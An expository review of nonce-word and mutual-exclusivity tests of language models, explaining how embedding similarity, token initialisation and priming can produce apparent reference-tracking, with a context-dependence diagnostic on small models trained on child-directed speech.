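# Embedding similarity versus reference in nonce-word tests of language models

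## Nonce words, mutual exclusivity and how a model scores an answer

A nonce word is an invented word, such as "dax", that a learner cannot have met before. Psychologists use nonce words to study how children decide what a new word refers to. In the classic experiment, a child sees a dog, which she can name, next to an object she cannot name, and hears "look at the dax!" Most children take "dax" to be the name of the unfamiliar object. Researchers have since adapted this task for language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which word comes next. A model can give the same answer as the child but may do so for a quite different reason. It represents every word as a list of numbers, and the list for the invented word can make one answer more likely regardless of the surrounding sentences.

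### The child's task

The task is older than its usual name, which comes from a 1988 paper by Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* (Banerjee and Gangopadhyay, 2026) reports that Markman and Wachtel showed 3-year-olds a familiar object and a novel one and said "show me the x", where x was a nonsense syllable. The children took the syllable as the name of the novel object. When only a familiar object was in view, they tended to resist a second name for it and took the syllable to mean a part or a property of the object.

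Mutual exclusivity (ME) is the tendency to take a new word as the name of the thing that has no name yet. The term has caused some confusion because, as Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020) point out in *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience*, psychologists have used it for the experiment, the behaviour, the inference behind the behaviour, and one particular theory of that inference. These distinctions matter at least as much for models, since a model could show the behaviour without making any inference.

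The behaviour is very robust in children. Lewis and colleagues pooled 146 effect sizes from 48 papers and found an average effect of 1.27 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. They also tested 154 children aged two and three on a tablet. The children picked a novel object over a familiar one 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Psychologists still disagree about why children do this.

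ME is one way to achieve referential disambiguation, which means using context to work out which of several candidates a word refers to. *When Language Background Does Not Matter* (Bleijlevens, Ciesla and Behne, 2025) tested both in the same 74 three-year-olds and 86 adults, using the invented words "ergi" and "sude". In one condition, an animated bear used an invented name to ask for one of two objects, one known and one unknown. In the other, both objects were unknown. The bear looked at the first object, left to answer a phone, and returned to find that the second had arrived. It then said "Oh cool!" and used the new word. Children and adults chose the intended object more often than chance in both conditions. In the second condition, they knew no name for either object, so only what had happened beforehand could show them which one the bear meant.

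Horst and Hout (2015), in *The Novel Object and Unusual Name (NOUN) Database*, explain that novel material lets experimenters measure what people learn in the experiment rather than what they already knew. Rare real words are a weaker safeguard. In their tablet test, Lewis and colleagues used words like "tongs", which a two-year-old probably does not know but might. *A new dynamic word learning task to diagnose language disorder* (2023) favours non-words because some children may partly know an infrequent word.

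The worry is greater with language models, because a model has usually read far more text than any experimenter can search. An existing word also has an old meaning that the model may already know. *WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) gave models the definition of a new word, then a puzzle that required understanding the word. The best model of that time, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, solved 78.6% of one set of puzzles and 68.5% of another when the word was invented. When the same sort of new definition was attached to an ordinary English word, it solved 75.6% and 60.4%.

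### What a text-only model does instead

Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, argued that machine learning should explain ME because children learn so much from so few examples of a word. They also noted that the child's guess may be wrong, since "dax" could be another word for a cup. A text-only model cannot point at a cup, so the experimenter has to describe the scene in writing. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, used a frame that reads, with sample words filled in, "there is a dog and a wug. the dax is the ___". Here "wug" stands for the unknown object and "dax" is the new name. Cacioli then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "dax" and "dog" in the blank, and counted the item as consistent with ME if "dax" was more probable.

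This task matches the child's less closely than it appears to. The child chooses between two objects, while the model ranks two words, one of which is the new word itself rather than the word that introduced the unknown object. To interpret the ranking, we need to know where the probabilities come from.

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. It represents each token with a list of numbers (a vector) called an embedding. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes the embeddings as a table with one column per token, and the model reads a token by looking up its column. Cacioli's models had a vocabulary of 8,020 tokens, and each column held 128 numbers in the smallest models and 512 in the largest.

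The layers of the network combine the embeddings of the text so far into a single vector at the last position, which we can call h. Every token w in the vocabulary also has an output vector, u_w. (Some models use one vector for both jobs; others keep two.) The token's raw score is the dot product h · u_w: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. A standard formula then turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one:

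p(w | text) = exp(h · u_w) / Σ_v exp(h · u_v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Embedding similarity is how closely two of these vectors point in the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) uses vectors that other researchers had fitted to people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. In those vectors "bird" has a cosine of 0.95 with "eagle", 0.92 with "bee", 0.82 with "penguin" and 0.08 with "cabinet", so "bee" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. A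 high cosine means that two items are alike in whatever the vectors record, which may not be the relation an experimenter has in mind.

Similarity affects the answer because two tokens with nearly the same output vector get nearly the same raw score in any context. If a model assigns a high probability to nouns in the blank, a nonce word whose vector resembles those of nouns also becomes more likely.

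Experimenters normally work with the log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability and is measured in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. In a toy example with made-up two-entry vectors, the text about the dog and the wug yields h = (2, 1), and the output vectors are (1.2, 0.6) for "dax" and (0.6, 0.4) for "dog".

- "dax" scores 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0, and exp(3.0) is about 20.
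- "dog" scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6, and exp(1.6) is about 5.

If the exponentiated logits of the whole vocabulary add up to 1,000, "dax" has a probability of 0.020 and "dog" has a probability of 0.005. Their log-probabilities are about −3.9 and −5.3, a difference of 1.4 nats. "Dax" is therefore roughly four times as likely as "dog", and the item counts as consistent with ME. Both probabilities are low, but the result depends only on which is higher. Saying that a model "prefers" an answer means only that it gives that answer a higher probability than the alternative.

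The sum over the vocabulary drops out of the comparison, which leaves

ln p(dax) − ln p(dog) = h · (u_dax − u_dog)

The context can affect the scores only through h, because the output vectors are fixed before the test. We therefore can't tell from a single lead of 1.4 nats how much of it came from the context. With the same text and the same h, if "dax" had the output vector (0.4, 0.3), its score would drop to 1.1 and "dog" would win by half a nat.

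Other experiments compare different things. Eisenschlos and colleagues built on puzzles such as the one in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and replaced "feared" with "plested". They put each candidate, the councilmen and the demonstrators, in the place of "they" and asked under which the rest of the sentence was likelier:

ln P(y | x, o₁) − ln P(y | x, o₂)

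where x is the text before the pronoun, o₁ and o₂ are the two candidates, and y is the ending, to which the researchers had attached the definition of the new word. Because y is the same on both sides, it does not matter directly that one candidate is a longer or rarer phrase than the other.

Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, scored whole sentences. They showed a model an invented verb in one word order, as in "She pilked the ball to mommy", then measured the probability it assigned to sentences using the verb in the other order, with "mommy" before "the ball". They averaged the log-probability over the tokens so that longer sentences would not score lower just because of their length. Rodriguez and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question: given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable? They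 divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If a model gives "Yes" 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the result is 0.75. The nonce word is not a candidate answer in this test, so its output vector cannot directly affect the comparison, though its embedding still affects h.

### A new spelling or a new token

There are two ways to give a model a nonce word, and they fail differently. The simpler is to type it. Eisenschlos and colleagues generated words such as "plest" and "sparn" from the one-, two- and three-letter sequences of English, so that they look like English words. No such word has an entry in the model's vocabulary, so the model splits it into pieces that do. This works with any model, without modification, but each piece already has an embedding shaped by the training data. A common nonce word may not be new to the model either. Psychologists have used "dax"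 in papers for decades, and a model trained on the web may well have been trained on those papers.

One can check how much a nonce word's pieces reveal by leaving out its definition. When Eisenschlos and colleagues did this, PaLM solved 52.0% of one set of puzzles and 51.9% of the other, where guessing gives 50%. The spellings alone were almost no help in that test.

The alternative is a nonce token, which the experimenter adds to the vocabulary. The experimenter knows that the model has never been trained on it, and it is easy to score because it is a single token. *Neologism Learning* uses a typical procedure, which adds one column to the embedding table for each new token and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In that work the model can read the new tokens but cannot produce them, because its predictions still cover only the old vocabulary. A test that offers the nonce word as a possible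 answer, as Cacioli's does, also needs an output vector for it. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes a method that supplies both input and output vectors. For each word that the model's vocabulary splits into pieces, the method extracts a single vector for the whole word from inside the model and derives the two new vectors from it.

A word with no meaning yet gives the experimenter nothing to extract, so they have to choose the numbers in its vector. *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models* (2024) shows why this choice matters. As long as the text contains only old words, adding new ones leaves h unchanged. Whether a new word displaces the model's old prediction then depends entirely on the new word's vector, and so on the initialisation, the rule that sets the vector's initial values.

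### Context or vectors?

When a model gives the "right" answer to a nonce-word test, it may have used the context, or the embedding vectors alone may have determined the answer. Researchers hold three views relevant to this question.

Cacioli holds that embedding similarity explains the result, because in 45 small models trained on speech to children, what looked like mutual exclusivity with nonce tokens came from the tokens' vectors and not from working out what the new word referred to. The opposing view is that models do track reference. Its best support comes from work on binding, a model's internal linking of two items in a text. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine much larger models, of 2 to 72 billion parameters, and traced how a model that has read "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" retrieves Ann when asked who loves pie. The texts use ordinary names and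 foods, so the study shows that models have a mechanism for tracking who goes with what, but not whether a nonce word triggers it. Rodriguez and colleagues hold that similarity and reference work together. The models they tested were more likely to extend "daxable" from one category to another when the second belonged to the first, and more likely still when the two categories were also similar.

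## The case for similarity: how a token's vector can decide the answer

The case for similarity starts from the score of a candidate t, h · u_t, which a word in the text can affect only by changing h. Suppose that a word c does this in the simplest possible way, by adding a multiple of its own embedding:

h′ = h + a · e_c

Here e_c is the embedding of c, and a is a number for how strongly c carries through to the position where the model makes its prediction. The score of t then changes by

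a (e_c · u_t) = a |e_c| |u_t| cos(e_c, u_t)

In models that use one vector for both reading and predicting a token, the cosine in the formula is the embedding similarity of c and t.

If a = 0.4 and every vector has length 3, the cosine is multiplied by 0.4 × 3 × 3 = 3.6. A candidate with a cosine of 0.1 to c gains 0.36 nats, which multiplies its odds by 1.4 relative to a word whose score has not changed. A candidate with a cosine of 0.6 gains 2.16 nats, which multiplies its odds by 8.7. If the two candidates were equally likely before c appeared, the one closer to c is now about six times as likely as the other.

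The same arithmetic can produce what looks like mutual exclusivity. In Cacioli's frame, "there is a dog and a wug. the dax is the ___", suppose "dog", "wug" and "dax" each add 0.4 of their vectors to h, and ignore the other words. If every pair of these words has a cosine of 0.1, "dax" gains 3.6 nats from its own appearance (the cosine of a vector with itself is 1) and 0.36 from each of the other two, for a total of 4.32. "Dog" gains the same amount, so the two are equally likely. But if the experimenter happened to give "wug" and "dax" nearly the same vector, "dax" would gain 3.6 nats twice and 0.36 once, for a total of 7.56, while "dog" would still gain 4.32. That 3.24-nat lead would make "dax" about 25 times as likely as "dog", and the item would count as consistent with ME. The result would be the same if the text read "the dax is not the wug, it is the ___", because the same three words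 would add the same three vectors.

The 3.6 nats that a word gains from its own appearance come from repetition priming, the rise in a word's probability because it has just occurred. In this example "dax" and "dog" gain equally only because their vectors are equally long. The gain grows with the square of the length. If the vector for "dog" had length 2, "dog" would gain 1.6 nats from its own appearance, and "dax" would be the more probable answer even without the contribution from "wug". Cosine similarity ignores length, so an experimenter who matches nonce tokens on cosine alone can miss this effect.

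This is a simplification, because a real model passes each embedding through many layers, which mix it with others, rotate it and rescale it before anything reaches h. More importantly, the layers compute a afresh for each text, and it can be large for one word, close to zero for another and negative for a third. A model could track reference through a, by giving "wug" more weight when the text implies that the dax is the wug and less when the text implies that it is not. So the similarity view and the reference view disagree largely about whether a depends on what the words refer to or only on which words are there.

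### One vector or two

A model's embeddings are "tied" if it uses the same vector for a token's input and output, and "untied" if it uses separate ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 and BERT as tied and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied, and those with 8 billion or more are untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) names Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as other recent tied models. Tying is attractive in small models because it saves so much space. The two sets of vectors take up over 73% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model, which is untied and has 70 million parameters.

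The formula above applies most directly to tied models. In an untied model, a word's input vector need not resemble its output vector. Lopardo and colleagues compared the two vectors of each token in an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and found an average cosine of 0.012. In Pythia-2.8B the average was −0.001. Adding the raw input vector of "dog" to h in such a model would not particularly favor "dog" as an answer, let alone "puppy". The layers have to convert the vector first. When the researchers applied the best linear conversion they could find, the average cosine in OLMo-1B rose to 0.574, so the two sets of vectors share a good deal of structure. Similarity can still affect the answer in an untied model, but only through what the layers have learned, and the cosine between two input vectors is a poorer guide to the size of the effect.

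Even in a tied model, the vector shared between input and output is mainly a record of where a word is likely to come next. After a similar linear conversion, the vectors of a tied OLMo-1B had an average cosine of 0.719 with the output vectors of the untied version and 0.525 with its input vectors. Lopardo and colleagues traced this to early training, when the corrections from predicting words are much larger than those from reading them.

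In a tied model, the vector an experimenter picks for "dax" affects both how the model processes "dax" in the text and how likely it is to output "dax" as an answer. In an untied model, the experimenter can change either one separately, which is useful for checking nonce vectors.

### What the starting vector does

An experimenter must choose starting values for a new word's vector, and a poor choice can badly distort the model's output. In *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, Hewitt (2021) added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the vocabulary of the smallest version of GPT-2, using the default setting of a popular software library, which fills new vectors with small random numbers. Given the words "Dogs are great because they are", the model continued with "Aragorn" four times, then "Frodo", then "Aragorn" again.

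The reason is that a vector close to zero has a dot product of about zero with any h, and exp(0) is 1. Whether 1 is a lot depends on Z, the sum of exp(h · u) over the old vocabulary, because the new token's probability is

p(new) = exp(h · u_new) / (Z + exp(h · u_new)) ≈ 1 / (Z + 1)

Training leaves the raw scores of some models large and negative. This doesn't matter while the vocabulary stays the same, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. But suppose a new token that scores 0 joins 50,000 old ones. If the old tokens each score −30, Z is about 0.000000005 and the new token takes practically all of the probability. If they each score 0, Z is 50,000 and the new token gets 0.00002. Hewitt found that the smallest GPT-2 often had large negative scores and GPT-2 large did not, so a method of adding tokens that is harmless in GPT-2 large can badly distort the smallest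 model's predictions.

Hewitt's remedy is to start each new token at the average of all the existing vectors. A short proof shows why this is safe. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials:

exp(h · mean(u)) ≤ Z / n

where n is the size of the old vocabulary. The new token can therefore never have a probability above 1/(n + 1), whatever the text.

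Averaging is good for someone who wants to add words without disturbing a model, but it would badly distort the results of a nonce-word test. In a model like the smallest GPT-2, a nonce token that starts near zero could get a higher probability than "dog" in almost any sentence. A nonce token that starts exactly at the average would get a lower probability than any word above about one in 50,000, and "dog" will normally be above that in a text that has just mentioned a dog. With the same model and the same sentences, an experimenter who started the token near zero would report strong mutual exclusivity, and one who started it at the average would report none. Averaging also gives every new token the same vector unless the experimenter adds random noise, so a model asked to choose between two such tokens could only return a tie.

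Other methods are meant to give a new token a meaning from the start. *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion* mentions several that combine the model's existing embeddings with word vectors trained separately across languages. This makes sense when the new tokens are real words of another language, but with a nonce word it would build an answer into the vector before the test began.

Training does not always correct a poor starting point, as Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) found in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*. They tested T5, a Google model from 2020, on COGS, in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. For "Emma liked the hedgehog", the formula has to record that Emma does the liking and the hedgehog is liked. The training examples contain "hedgehog" only once, as part of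 a subject, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat". The test then uses it as an object. A model that can do this seems to have learned that a noun can appear in any position where other nouns appear.

The catch is that T5 had already been trained on a trillion tokens of web text, which surely included sentences with hedgehogs as objects. So Kim and colleagues replaced the 21 restricted words with ones that T5 could not have met. In one version these were strings of letters such as "bahufowu", and the researchers searched T5's training text to make sure that none of them occurred there. In another version they were new tokens with new vectors, which started either at random values, at the average of the existing vectors plus some noise, or at the values of spare vectors that T5 had never used. The researchers then trained T5-base on the task for 300,000 steps with each kind of replacement. The accuracies,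 in percent, were:

| Form of the restricted word | Full generalisation test | New role for the word | Same role as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real word | 83 | 96 | 97 |
| New spelling | 64–69 | 74–80 | 70–78 |
| New token, random vector | 32 | 37 | 79 |
| New token, averaged vector | 6 | 7 | 38 |
| New token, unused vector | 6 | 7 | 40 |

The full test includes some sentences with unfamiliar structures, which T5 nearly always gets wrong regardless of which words they contain. The column for new roles excludes these sentences.

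The models could write the new tokens but put them into incorrect formulas. Kim and colleagues checked in two ways that the models could produce these tokens, which would be impossible if they always gave them lower probabilities than old ones. They made sure that every model had perfectly learned the training examples that contained the new tokens. They also looked at the wrong answers and found that about 97% of the models' outputs on the new-role sentences contained at least one new token, as they should.

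The last column of the table addresses another possible explanation, that the tokens were simply unfamiliar. In that column, the restricted word appears in new sentences but keeps the role it had in training. Tokens with random vectors reached 79%, about the same as the new spellings. When the role changed, the tokens with random vectors fell to 37%, while the new spellings hardly changed. So unfamiliarity explains some of the loss with random vectors but not most of it.

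With random new vectors, a T5-small fully pretrained on ordinary text scored 28%, while an identical network trained from scratch scored 75%. This is probably because the network trained from scratch learns all its vectors together, while the pretrained one has already settled into an arrangement that the new vectors do not fit. However, accuracy did not fall steadily with more pretraining. It dropped to 52% after 50 million tokens, then rose to 79% after 100 million.

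T5 is an old model, and COGS tests grammar rather than reference, but the study is valuable for nonce-word tests because it isolates the effect of the vector. Among the new-token versions, changing only the initialisation lowered the score from 32% to 6%. As Kim and colleagues point out, a system that worked with abstract rules would do equally well with any of these words. Negative results also need careful interpretation, since a model may fail with a nonce token because of its vector and succeed with a nonce spelling.

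### Passing a test without learning anything

Kim and colleagues' results show that a token's vector can spoil a model's performance. The case for similarity also requires evidence that a vector can lead a model to the right answer when the model has learned nothing about the word. The best example comes from a test of word classes.

Kim and Smolensky (2021) based the test in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models* on an experiment with infants. Someone who hears "I saw a blick" knows at once that "blick" is a noun and can say "the blick jumped". To see whether BERT could do the same, they trained it on one sentence for each of two spare tokens in its vocabulary, such as "A w1 needs two people" for a noun and "She w2 at the group" for a verb. BERT fills in blanks using the words on both sides, so they gave it new sentences with a noun or a verb missing and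 compared the probabilities of the two tokens. They counted an item as correct if the noun-like token was more probable where a noun belonged, or the verb-like token where a verb belonged.

During training, Kim and Smolensky froze everything in BERT except the vectors of the two tokens. Training could only move these two vectors, so the model could not learn any new rule about nouns or verbs. Accuracy ranged from 67% for nouns against adverbs to 88% for nouns against verbs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT needed an average of 51 passes over its two sentences to get there, whereas a person needs only one. The results also varied with which spare tokens the researchers picked, and so with where the vectors started. Kim and Smolensky called success on the test necessary but not sufficient for abstraction, and suggested checking whether a whole region of the vector space would give the same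 success, or just isolated points.

Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, made that check. They first tracked the new tokens' vectors during training. Wherever the vectors started, they moved towards those of known words of the same class, such as nouns. Misra and Kim then assigned vectors to new tokens without training BERT on any sentences containing them. They drew a two-dimensional map of BERT's vectors for 500 known words from each class, chose 20 random points in the area each class occupied, and converted these points back into full vectors for the new tokens.

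The untrained tokens still passed, with accuracy ranging from 0.70 for adjectives against verbs to 0.93 for adjectives against adverbs. In all three comparisons involving adverbs, they did better than the tokens Kim and Smolensky had trained on example sentences. For nouns against adverbs, for instance, the untrained tokens scored 0.89 and the trained ones 0.67.

This comes close to proving that a token's vector can decide the answer. The experimenters chose vectors that resembled those of nouns, and the model treated the tokens as nouns. Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that BERT had worked out what kind of word each token was.

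But the result has limits as evidence about reference. BERT still had to recognise from the surrounding sentence that a noun was missing, so its answer also depended on context. Word class is also a much coarser property than reference. A noun-like vector makes "dax" more probable wherever a noun fits, but it cannot by itself settle whether "dax" means the dog or the wug, since both are nouns. For that, the vector would have to be close to one particular candidate, or to something else in the text that favours one. Misra and Kim took their finding as evidence that a learner can behave as though it had an abstract category simply by storing new words near familiar examples, and did not present it as a debunking.

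### Priming with ordinary words

If words in a text add something like their own vectors to h, the effect should show up with ordinary words too, and it does. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in people, called semantic priming, in which people respond faster to "pilot" just after seeing "airplane".

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, took 2,112 word triples from human priming experiments, each with a target word, a related word and an unrelated word. They put either the related or the unrelated word before a sentence with the target missing, as in "airplane. I want to become a ___" and "table. I want to become a ___", and measured how much more probable the target was after the related word. BERT showed clear priming, but mostly when the sentence gave little information about the missing word.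 The effect was largest in an empty frame, "the last word of this sentence is ___", and shrank steadily as the sentence became more informative. In the empty frame, synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category had the strongest effects. The antonym result fits an explanation based on vector similarity, because opposites such as "deep" and "shallow" occur in the same sorts of sentences, and those sentences shape their vectors.

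Nonce-word tests tend to use this vulnerable kind of frame. "The dax is the ___" barely narrows down the answer. The frame has to be this open, because otherwise the model could answer without relying on the new word.

In more informative sentences, a related word often made the target less likely. The formula predicts some of this. In a sentence about how a young artist spent many hours a day, BERT gave "painting" a probability of 0.79 after the unrelated word "champagne". After "drawing", it gave "drawing" 0.88 and "painting" only 0.10. Both words gain from "drawing", but "drawing" gains more because nothing is closer to it than itself. Another example is harder to explain. In "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after the word "meteorite". After "pork", "bacon" dropped out of the top five, behind "eggs", "potatoes", "tea", "pancakes" and "cheese".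 The vector for "tea" is very unlikely to be closer to "pork" than the vector for "bacon" is. The rest of the sentence must have changed what "pork" contributed, which the simple formula cannot capture because its a is fixed.

BERT is small and dated, but newer models show a related effect, which Gonen, Blevins and colleagues named semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). When they gave GPT-4o the text "He likes yellow. He works as a", it answered "school bus driver". To measure this, they compared a model's answers with and without the irrelevant word and checked which was closer to that word in meaning. Without leakage, each would be closer half the time. In all 13 models they tested, the answer given with the irrelevant word was closer well over half the time. For GPT-4o the rate was between 70% and 85%, depending on how they measured similarity.

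*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether the models were making reasonable inferences about one person, since someone who likes yellow may really be a little more likely to drive a yellow bus. It compared texts like "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is" with texts like "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", using 246 such concepts and nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Llama 3.1. If the models were drawing conclusions about Henry, the koalas should not have affected Michael's food. Every model still leaked well above the chance rate when the names differed, and four of the nine leaked more than when the names matched.

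The results were much the same for gender stereotypes. "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" gives some information about the person, while "someone walked past a cosmetics store" gives almost none. In four models, the first kind of sentence shifted the log-odds of "she" against "he" by an average of 0.81 nats in the stereotyped direction, and the second by 0.66. Merely mentioning the store thus had 81% of the effect of saying that the person shopped there. The share ranged from 63% in Qwen 2.5 7B to 92% in Mistral 7B.

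Of the evidence from ordinary words, this fits the similarity view best, since it shows words affecting an answer largely regardless of whom they describe. It doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, Chen and colleagues asked questions that the text didn't answer, so the models couldn't use reference to find the answer. A model whose answer about Michael's dinner is influenced by the mention of koalas might still answer correctly when asked who likes koalas. Second, the leakage rates were calculated with separate similarity models, not the tested models' own embeddings. Koalas and eucalyptus are associated because people mention them together, and a model could have learned that link in its layers without giving the two words similar vectors.

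Sentence structure can also prime a model. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) studied this effect in seven models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. English has two ways to describe giving, "gave a toy to the man" and "gave the man a toy". After a sentence with one of these structures, the models more often used the same structure to complete a new sentence, even when the two sentences had no content in common. The effect was usually stronger when the new sentence was about someone from the first. Completions that copied the structure were also closer to the first sentence in meaning. When the two sentences were unrelated, the copying completions from the model Phi-2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 to the first sentence, compared with 0.26 for its other completions. Pucci and colleagues note that this link between structure and meaning is not evidence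 that one causes the other. For nonce-word tests, the finding means that a repeated sentence frame can also affect the answer, and that comparing word vectors alone will not reveal this effect.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that three simple quantities together explained up to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities that models assign to words in ordinary sentences. The quantities were how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in the training text (its 5-gram probability), and how similar it is to its context. They measured similarity as the cosine between the word's vector and the average vector of the words before it. They ran the analysis at more than 1,400 points during the training of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters.

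That figure describes models at an early stage of training, when they have learned little more than which words are common. At this peak, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then fell as training continued, most of all in the largest models, but never below 50%. Most of the peak came from word frequency rather than similarity. Still, similarity continued to predict the models' probabilities to the end of training, even after the researchers controlled for the other two quantities.

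In the same paper, Michaelov and colleagues caution that earlier work provides strong evidence that similarity correlates with models' predictions, but "no direct evidence that contextual semantic similarity plays an explicit causal role" in them. They also explain how the correlation could arise without such a role. The next word in any coherent text tends to be related to the words before it, so a model that predicted text perfectly, by whatever means, would favour words similar to their context. This would be true even of a model that tracked exactly who did what to whom.

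The priming experiments partly avoid this problem because they change a word and observe the result. When BERT assigns "pilot" a higher probability after "airplane" than after "table", the swap is the cause. But the swap can't show which property of "airplane" matters, because the word differs from "table" both in its vector and in everything else BERT has learned about it. BERT has learned nothing about a nonce token, so an experimenter can change the token's vector and nothing else.

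## The case for similarity: a test that removes the context

Cacioli took the opposite approach, changing the text around the nonce tokens and leaving their vectors alone. If a model answers "dax" because it has worked out which object the dax is, it should stop doing so when there are no longer two objects in the text to choose between. It may well keep answering "dax" if the answer comes from the tokens' vectors. Cacioli calls this comparison the context-dependence diagnostic.

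### Forty-five small models trained on speech to children

Cacioli trained the models on AO-CHILDES, a collection of about four million tokens of transcribed American English speech to children aged one to six. Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) explain in *BabyBERTa* that most of it is casual talk recorded at home, with some from laboratory activities such as reading a book together. The sentences average 6.4 words, compared with 24.7 in Wikipedia, and at least 40% of them are questions. Children show ME after hearing speech of this kind, so the corpus is a reasonable choice for testing whether a learner can pick up ME from the words alone.

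Adults often repeat themselves when they talk to small children. Haga, Fukatsu and colleagues (2024), in *BabyLM Challenge*, give a typical example, in which an adult says "You can take the pig and the cat and put them there", asks "Can you put them there?" and, a moment later, asks whether the child can put the pig there too. Linguists call this a variation set, meaning several sentences, usually in a row, that express much the same intention in slightly different words. Depending on the recordings, an estimated 20% to 58% of utterances repeat words from a neighbouring one. A model trained to predict the next word in such speech should therefore learn that a noun it has just read is likely to come up again. ME requires something closer to the reverse, because the learner has to suppress a familiar noun when a new name appears.

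Cacioli first ran a pilot with BabyBERTa, a small eight-layer model that Huebner's team had trained on this corpus to fill in blanks, as BERT does. BabyBERTa scored 80.5% on a test of simple grammar, close to the 81.0% scored by a model with about 15 times as many parameters and 6,000 times as much training text. But in Cacioli's pilot, the earlier sentences of a text had no effect on BabyBERTa's answers.

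This is because Huebner and colleagues trained BabyBERTa on one sentence at a time, which raised its score on their grammar test by a point or two but gave it no chance to learn that one sentence bears on the next. Cacioli accepts that a fill-in-the-blank model trained on longer passages might behave differently. The null result is therefore very little evidence about ME.

For the main experiment, Cacioli switched to the design of GPT-2, which reads from left to right and can take in several sentences. The models had 2.9, 8.9 or 33.5 million parameters and made 5, 10 or 20 passes through the corpus during training. Cacioli trained each of the nine combinations of size and training length, called cells, five times from different random starting values, or seeds, for a total of 45 models.

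Cacioli also pre-registered the experiment, recording the test items and predictions in advance. Pre-registration is particularly useful for nonce-word tests, which involve so many choices of words, sentence frames and vectors that an experimenter who saw the results first could probably find a version to support almost any conclusion.

Cacioli's 45 models varied considerably in quality, with perplexities from 15.2 to 57.8. Perplexity is the standard measure, and lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

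### Five versions of one prompt

Each item in the diagnostic uses one familiar noun, which Cacioli writes as FAM, and two nonce tokens, NONCE1 and NONCE2. In the earlier example these are "dog", "wug" and "dax". The model counts as showing ME on an item if

P(NONCE2) > P(FAM)

at the blank, that is, if "dax" is more probable than "dog".

The models had not been trained on the nonce tokens, so Cacioli had to choose their vectors. Cacioli initialized each one from the vectors of rare nouns and added random noise. Using rare nouns avoids the problems that Hewitt's work showed with near-zero and averaged vectors. It gives the token the grammar of a noun, so it fits the blank, without the strong associations of a common noun like "cup". The noise keeps two nonce tokens from having identical vectors.

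But it does not make them very different. Tokens that all start from rare nouns are likely to be more similar to one another than to "dog", and Cacioli's explanation of the results depends on this.

The diagnostic presents each item in five versions. In outline, with the sample words filled in, the prompts and the average number of items out of eight in which "dax" beat "dog" were:

| Condition | Prompt | Items won by "dax" (of 8) |
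|---|---|---|
| Nonce only | there is a wug. the dax is the ___ | 6.0 |
| No preamble | the dax is the ___ | 3.1 |
| Full context | there is a dog and a wug. the dax is the ___ | 2.7 |
| Swapped order | there is a wug and a dog. the dax is the ___ | 2.3 |
| Familiar only | there is a dog. the dax is the ___ | 0.7 |

If the models were using mutual exclusivity, "dax" should do best with the full context. Only the full context and the version with the order swapped include both an object that already has a familiar name and one that does not, which the inference requires.

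In the results, however, "dax" did best when the text mentioned the wug but not the dog, which left no familiar object to rule out. Removing the dog raised the number of items that counted as ME from 2.7 to 6.0, while removing the whole first sentence raised it only slightly, to 3.1. Even in the full context, "dax" won only about a third of the items, so the models did not favour the ME answer overall, and the question was why "dax" won as often as it did.

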